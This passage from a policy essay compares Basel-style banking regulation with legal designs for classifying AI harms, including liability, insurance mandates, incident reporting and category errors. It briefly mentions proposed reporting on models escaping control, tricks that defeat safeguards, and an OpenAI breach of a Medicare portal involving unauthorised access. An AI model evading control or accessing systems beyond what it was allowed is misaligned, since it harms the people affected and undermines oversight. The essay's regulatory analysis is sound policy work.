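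Liability law can move the loss to the company, and American politicians in both parties have taken up the idea. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a conflict over who pays. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a proposal by Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If such efforts succeed, the Basel approach will fit AI companies better.

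The fit would still be imperfect because a company can only pay what it has. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers may not be able to, because they mostly own software and brands and depend on skilled staff, who can leave. Trout's figures date from 2025, when some of these developers were growing very fast, so some that looked unable to pay then may be able to now. Liability also does little for people who don't know what harmed them.

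### Many authorities, each with a part

Banking has many supervisors, but each one looks at a whole bank and can see its bad loans, trading losses and frauds. After the benefits office's failure, each regulator would look at its own part, and perhaps nobody would look at the other offices that use the same model.

The EU has tried to deal with one such overlap by exclusion. Some AI models are part of very large platforms or search engines, which must already assess their risks under the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues explain that Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes these companies have also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. For these models, the AI Act's duties then matter only for the remaining risks.

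The three scholars doubt that this works if companies assess the platform and the model separately. They want companies to assess the two together, because the combination can create risks that neither has alone. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer misleads the person who asked, but a search engine that puts the same answer above its results can mislead millions. A company that tests only the model will find an ordinary error rate, and if it examines only the search engine, it may find nothing new in how pages are ranked.

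Lawmakers could provide a single view across AI developers more easily than a common unit of measurement. Mehta proposes a government coordinator that would collect reports from all the leading developers and look for patterns, such as the same trick defeating two companies' safeguards in the same period. He concedes that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how closely banks were connected.

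### What could replace the capital cushion

Under the 1988 Accord, spare capital absorbed a bank's losses whether or not anyone had classified them. A large AI company's wealth doesn't work the same way, because victims can draw on it only through a settlement or a judgment. For that they need a legal ground, which means that somebody has to classify the harm. Mehta adds that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply money to a failing financial system, but nobody could do anything comparable if a harmful AI system spread.

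Compulsory insurance is the closest financial substitute. Trout compares two kinds of mandate. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund his research. A broad and shallow mandate would require many developers and users of AI to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He expects insurers to exclude the worst risks, compete on price and make little effort to assess risk, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

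Trout prefers a narrow and deep mandate, under which a few leading developers would have to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophic risks and could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. A $200 million policy would then cost $12 million to $20 million, compared with $100,000 to $1 million for an ordinary cyber policy of the same size. He expects insurers to refuse limits far beyond $500 million. He would therefore push developers to form a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power operators did, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if the developers don't.

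Neither mandate would recreate the cushion. The broad mandate would resemble it only until insurers wrote their exclusions. The narrow mandate avoids exclusions by naming the risks it covers, but wrongly stopped benefit payments are not among them. Insurers are also pulling back from AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to build an American market for AI insurance.

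Trout's remarks on unforeseen risks do support giving new harms a name. He observes that neither markets nor governments foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the lengthy Covid lockdowns. Once insurers recognise a danger, even with poor models, they get much better at pricing and managing it. In the 1990s, stories about the year 2000 computer bug led insurers to exclude it from cover and press customers to repair their systems.

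A general duty of care would require companies to take precautions but not to set money aside. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes one that American senators were negotiating in September 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators also debated letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), thought it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections.

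Such a duty would apply whichever other law covered the harm, so, like the cushion, it would not require classifying the harm first. But the word "catastrophic" would exclude everything that happened at the benefits office. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include California's rules for companion chatbots, depending on the wording. In that case, a general duty about catastrophes would replace a specific one that covers smaller harms.

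Incident reporting compensates nobody, but people can learn of a loss through it, which the capital cushion never made possible. In Mehta's version, companies, outside testers and researchers would send reports to the coordinator, which would pass them to standing teams with prepared plans. He wants reports on dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's behaviour. Stopped payments are not on his list, so a scheme for everyday harms would need to accept reports on a wider range of incidents.

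Reporting is the easiest of the three substitutes to make broad. If a company reports a harm that turns out to belong to another authority, an email can correct the mistake, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake may pay millions. However, Mehta warns that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or pressure them. He suggests legal limits on the use of the data and regular votes on whether to continue the scheme.

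### Category errors

People can also be completely confident about which category something belongs in and be wrong. Michael Hsu, who supervised America's national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, calls this a category error in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics. He distinguishes two versions, both from recent banking crises.

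In the years before 2008, investors and regulators treated everything with the top credit rating, AAA, as equally safe, from the bonds of solid companies to slices of complicated bundles of risky mortgage debt. In Hsu's account, the category was too broad and let the danger grow unseen. The second error was an outdated list of categories. Banks and supervisors used to divide deposits into retail and wholesale, or by whether they paid interest. When Silicon Valley Bank lost the market's confidence in 2023, the important distinction was between deposits the government insured and those it didn't, because uninsured depositors were the ones who rushed to withdraw their money.

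Hsu sees the same danger in how banks classify AI. Banks have separate rules for models, software and outside services, and a product like ChatGPT has features of all three. A bank can force it into the existing rules, adapt and combine them, or write separate rules for AI. Hsu warns against forcing it into the existing rules. Even applying all three sets could be a mistake if none of them deals with what is new, such as an AI agent that researches and trades shares unsupervised. He doesn't think any approach is best for every bank yet, and advises banks and regulators to look at outcomes and revisit their classifications often.

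His examples are good evidence that an old category can hide a new danger, but weaker evidence for creating a separate category for AI, because AAA was itself a category that people trusted too much. A single class for "AI risk" could lead to the same mistake by treating a recipe app and an autonomous trading agent alike. Both examples also come from disasters, which get written about more than classifications that held up.

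*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) raises a related problem, which is that a system can change after it has been validated. Basel's guidance on operational and model risk relies on validating a model at one moment, and the usual rules for automated trading limit what a system may do. Neither checks whether the way the system makes decisions has drifted since the bank validated it, so a system can stay in a category that no longer fits. Mehta's response, for his own reporting scheme, is to review the categories at least once a year, with a faster procedure for emergencies, and he cites Basel's repeated revisions as a precedent.

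### Three designs

Lawmakers who want a category for AI harms have at least three ways to write it.

The simplest definition is a pure exclusion clause, which would make an AI authority responsible for every harm from an AI system that privacy, security, discrimination and product-safety law do not cover. The version considered here classifies each harm separately, because a rule that classified whole events would exclude every event that involved a leak, along with the event's other harms. The clause would be short, would not duplicate existing regulators' work, and would make clear who must deal with a harm that plainly falls to no other regulator. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation shows that such a law can work, at least when it positively defines the danger it covers.

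A second design follows Basel and defines the category by causes. No legislature has considered the following sentence, which is only a draft:

AI operational risk could be defined as the risk of harm to any person or organisation resulting from inadequate or failed design, testing, supervision or use of an AI system, or from outside interference with it.

The draft covers "harm to any person or organisation" where Basel covers "loss", so it counts what happens to outsiders. Its "outside interference" is narrower than Basel's "external events". The best argument for this design is that people can use it without first deciding which other laws apply. Power notes that some people saw operational risk as a function that oversees the conditions in which banks manage credit and market risk, a view on which it was never a leftover category. A cause-based AI category could similarly cut across privacy,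 security and discrimination law. It would not need Basel's rules against double counting unless lawmakers attached a charge to it.

The third design has four parts:

1. A list names known harms and gives each one an authority. At the start these are leaks of personal data, unauthorised access to computers, unlawful discrimination and injuries from defective products.
2. For any other harm, a company must take feasible steps against a danger that it knows or should know about. This residual duty applies only if the danger could kill or seriously injure someone, or do the same harm to at least 100 people.
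3. A company must report every listed event, and every other event above that threshold, within 72 hours of discovering it. All reports go to one address.
4. Each year the AI authority reviews the reports that fell outside the list and proposes new headings for harms that recur.

The 72 hours and the 100 people are placeholders. This design is more complicated than the others, but it gives precise rules where people have experience and a general rule where they don't. The harm threshold is typical of catch-all duties in workplace and product law.

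### The designs in four cases

The table applies each design to the invented benefits office, OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the deaths of teenagers who used companion chatbots, and the sexualised images that users made with Grok. The third design starts with only the four general headings above, because a list that already named all four cases would make the comparison unfair. Lawmakers have since named companion chatbots in California and intimate images in the EU, but the third design leaves these out of its starting list.

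| Case | Design | What it catches | Who acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Exclusion clause | About 270 of the stopped payments, and perhaps some of the hospital admissions | AI authority, once the others have decided what they cover | The connection between the leak and the other harms |
| Benefits office | Cause-based definition | The leak, the stopped payments and the admissions | AI authority, alongside existing regulators | Admissions that nobody connects to the software |
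| Benefits office | List and duty | The leak and the discrimination on the list, the rest under the duty | Listed authorities and the AI authority, from one report | Admissions that nobody connects to the software |
| Medicare portal | Exclusion clause | Probably nothing, because computer crime law covers the subject | Police, if they can prove intent | The whole breach |
| Medicare portal | Cause-based definition | The breach, if the agency's cost of dealing with it counts as harm | AI authority | A similar breach that costs the victim nothing |
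| Medicare portal | List and duty | The breach, as unauthorised access | Security authority | Breaches that the company never notices |
| Companion chatbots | Exclusion clause | Deaths, until courts treat the app as a product | AI authority, then the courts | Later deaths of the same kind |
| Companion chatbots | Cause-based definition | Deaths that investigators can trace to poor design or testing | AI authority | Harm from a chatbot that works as its maker intended |
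| Companion chatbots | List and duty | Deaths and serious injuries under the duty, later under a heading of their own | AI authority | Milder harm, such as dependence, to fewer than 100 people |
| Intimate images | Exclusion clause | Little, because privacy law covers photographs of identifiable people | Existing regulators and police | Makers of the tools, where existing laws bind only the users |
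| Intimate images | Cause-based definition | Images from general tools with weak safeguards | AI authority | Apps built to make such images |
| Intimate images | List and duty | Large-scale cases under the duty, later under a heading of their own | AI authority | One image of one classmate |

The exclusion clause would have been most useful for the chatbot deaths before the ruling in Florida. After it, new deaths might have fallen outside the AI authority's remit just as the authority had learned something about such cases.

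The cause-based definition misses apps built to undress people in photographs, because they work as their makers intend and nothing has failed. Banks seldom have this problem because their losses are usually unwanted. Lawmakers could add "or from a harmful purpose" to the draft, but investigators would then have to judge companies' purposes as well as their mistakes.

In the Medicare case, the reporting deadline would have made the biggest difference. OpenAI emailed the agency at least 29 days after its security staff documented the breach, so a 72-hour rule would have required the report at least 26 days earlier. The other two designs could include the same deadline, but under the exclusion clause the company's lawyers could argue that the deadline did not apply because computer crime law already covered the breach.

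The threshold of 100 people could also miss widespread harm. If fifty benefits offices using the same model each wrongly stopped 60 people's payments, no office would reach the threshold, although 3,000 people would have lost money. Lawmakers would have to require a count of victims across all the products that contain a model, and perhaps only the company that trained it could do that.

### Certainty, coverage, misfiling and data

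The third design provides good legal certainty for the harms on its list but less for the rest, where companies get less notice of what the duty requires. The words "feasible" and "knows or should know" help, as similar limits have in American workplace law. The cause-based draft depends heavily on how "inadequate" is interpreted. Basel could use that word safely because a bank that misjudges it ends up with slightly wrong records or capital, while an AI company might face a large fine. The exclusion clause is the least certain because companies would have to work out how far four other laws reach before they knew whether it applied to them.

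The exclusion clause can miss new harms even though it has no list to go out of date, because a new harm often occurs together with an old one or resembles it closely enough for an existing law to apply. The cause-based definition covers new kinds of failure, however they combine, but not intentional harm. The third design covers harm from any cause, but only above its threshold. None of the three does much about slow changes such as a general loss of trust in what people see online.

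Companies have a reason to mislabel events when the label affects how much they pay. Banks' departments had a reason to record frauds as credit losses, and an AI company would have a similar reason under the exclusion clause. If a leak of health records carried a fine of $1 million under privacy law and the AI authority could impose $5 million, the company would call every event a leak. A busy privacy regulator might prefer a different label. Under the cause-based definition, the company could blame a hacker or a careless customer, but the event would stay in the category because the draft includes interference and misuse. Under the third design, the label matters less because every report goes to the same place, though a company could still understate the number of people harmed, for example by claiming 99, to stay below the threshold.

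Basel set a floor to limit how far banks could understate their risk. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100 and the bank's own model puts them at 50, the bank must use at least 72.5. Mehta would apply the same idea to AI by requiring developers to publish their own score next to a standard one, giving outside auditors the right to check both, and penalizing serious misreporting. For a category of harms, the equivalent would be for the authority to choose the heading for each harm and count the victims itself.

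The cause-based definition would produce the most useful data, because it would stay the same while the laws around it changed. Supervisors could add event types and labels, as the EU has done for banks. The exclusion clause would produce the least useful data, since the total could fall whenever a court extended one of the four laws. The third design has a milder version of this problem. For example, the authority might receive 40 reports outside the list in one year, 15 of them about chatbots, and then give chatbots their own heading. If it received 30 reports outside the list the next year, the number would seem to have fallen from 40 to 30, but without the chatbots it would have risen from 25 to 30. The authority can avoid this mistake by adding the new heading to old reports while keeping the original one.

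Lawmakers could also combine the designs. A company would report any event that fits the cause-based draft or passes the threshold, without first needing a lawyer's opinion on four other laws. The duties would come from the list and the residual duty. The exclusion clause could still determine which authority acts. If no listed authority took up a report within, say, ten days, the AI authority would have to.
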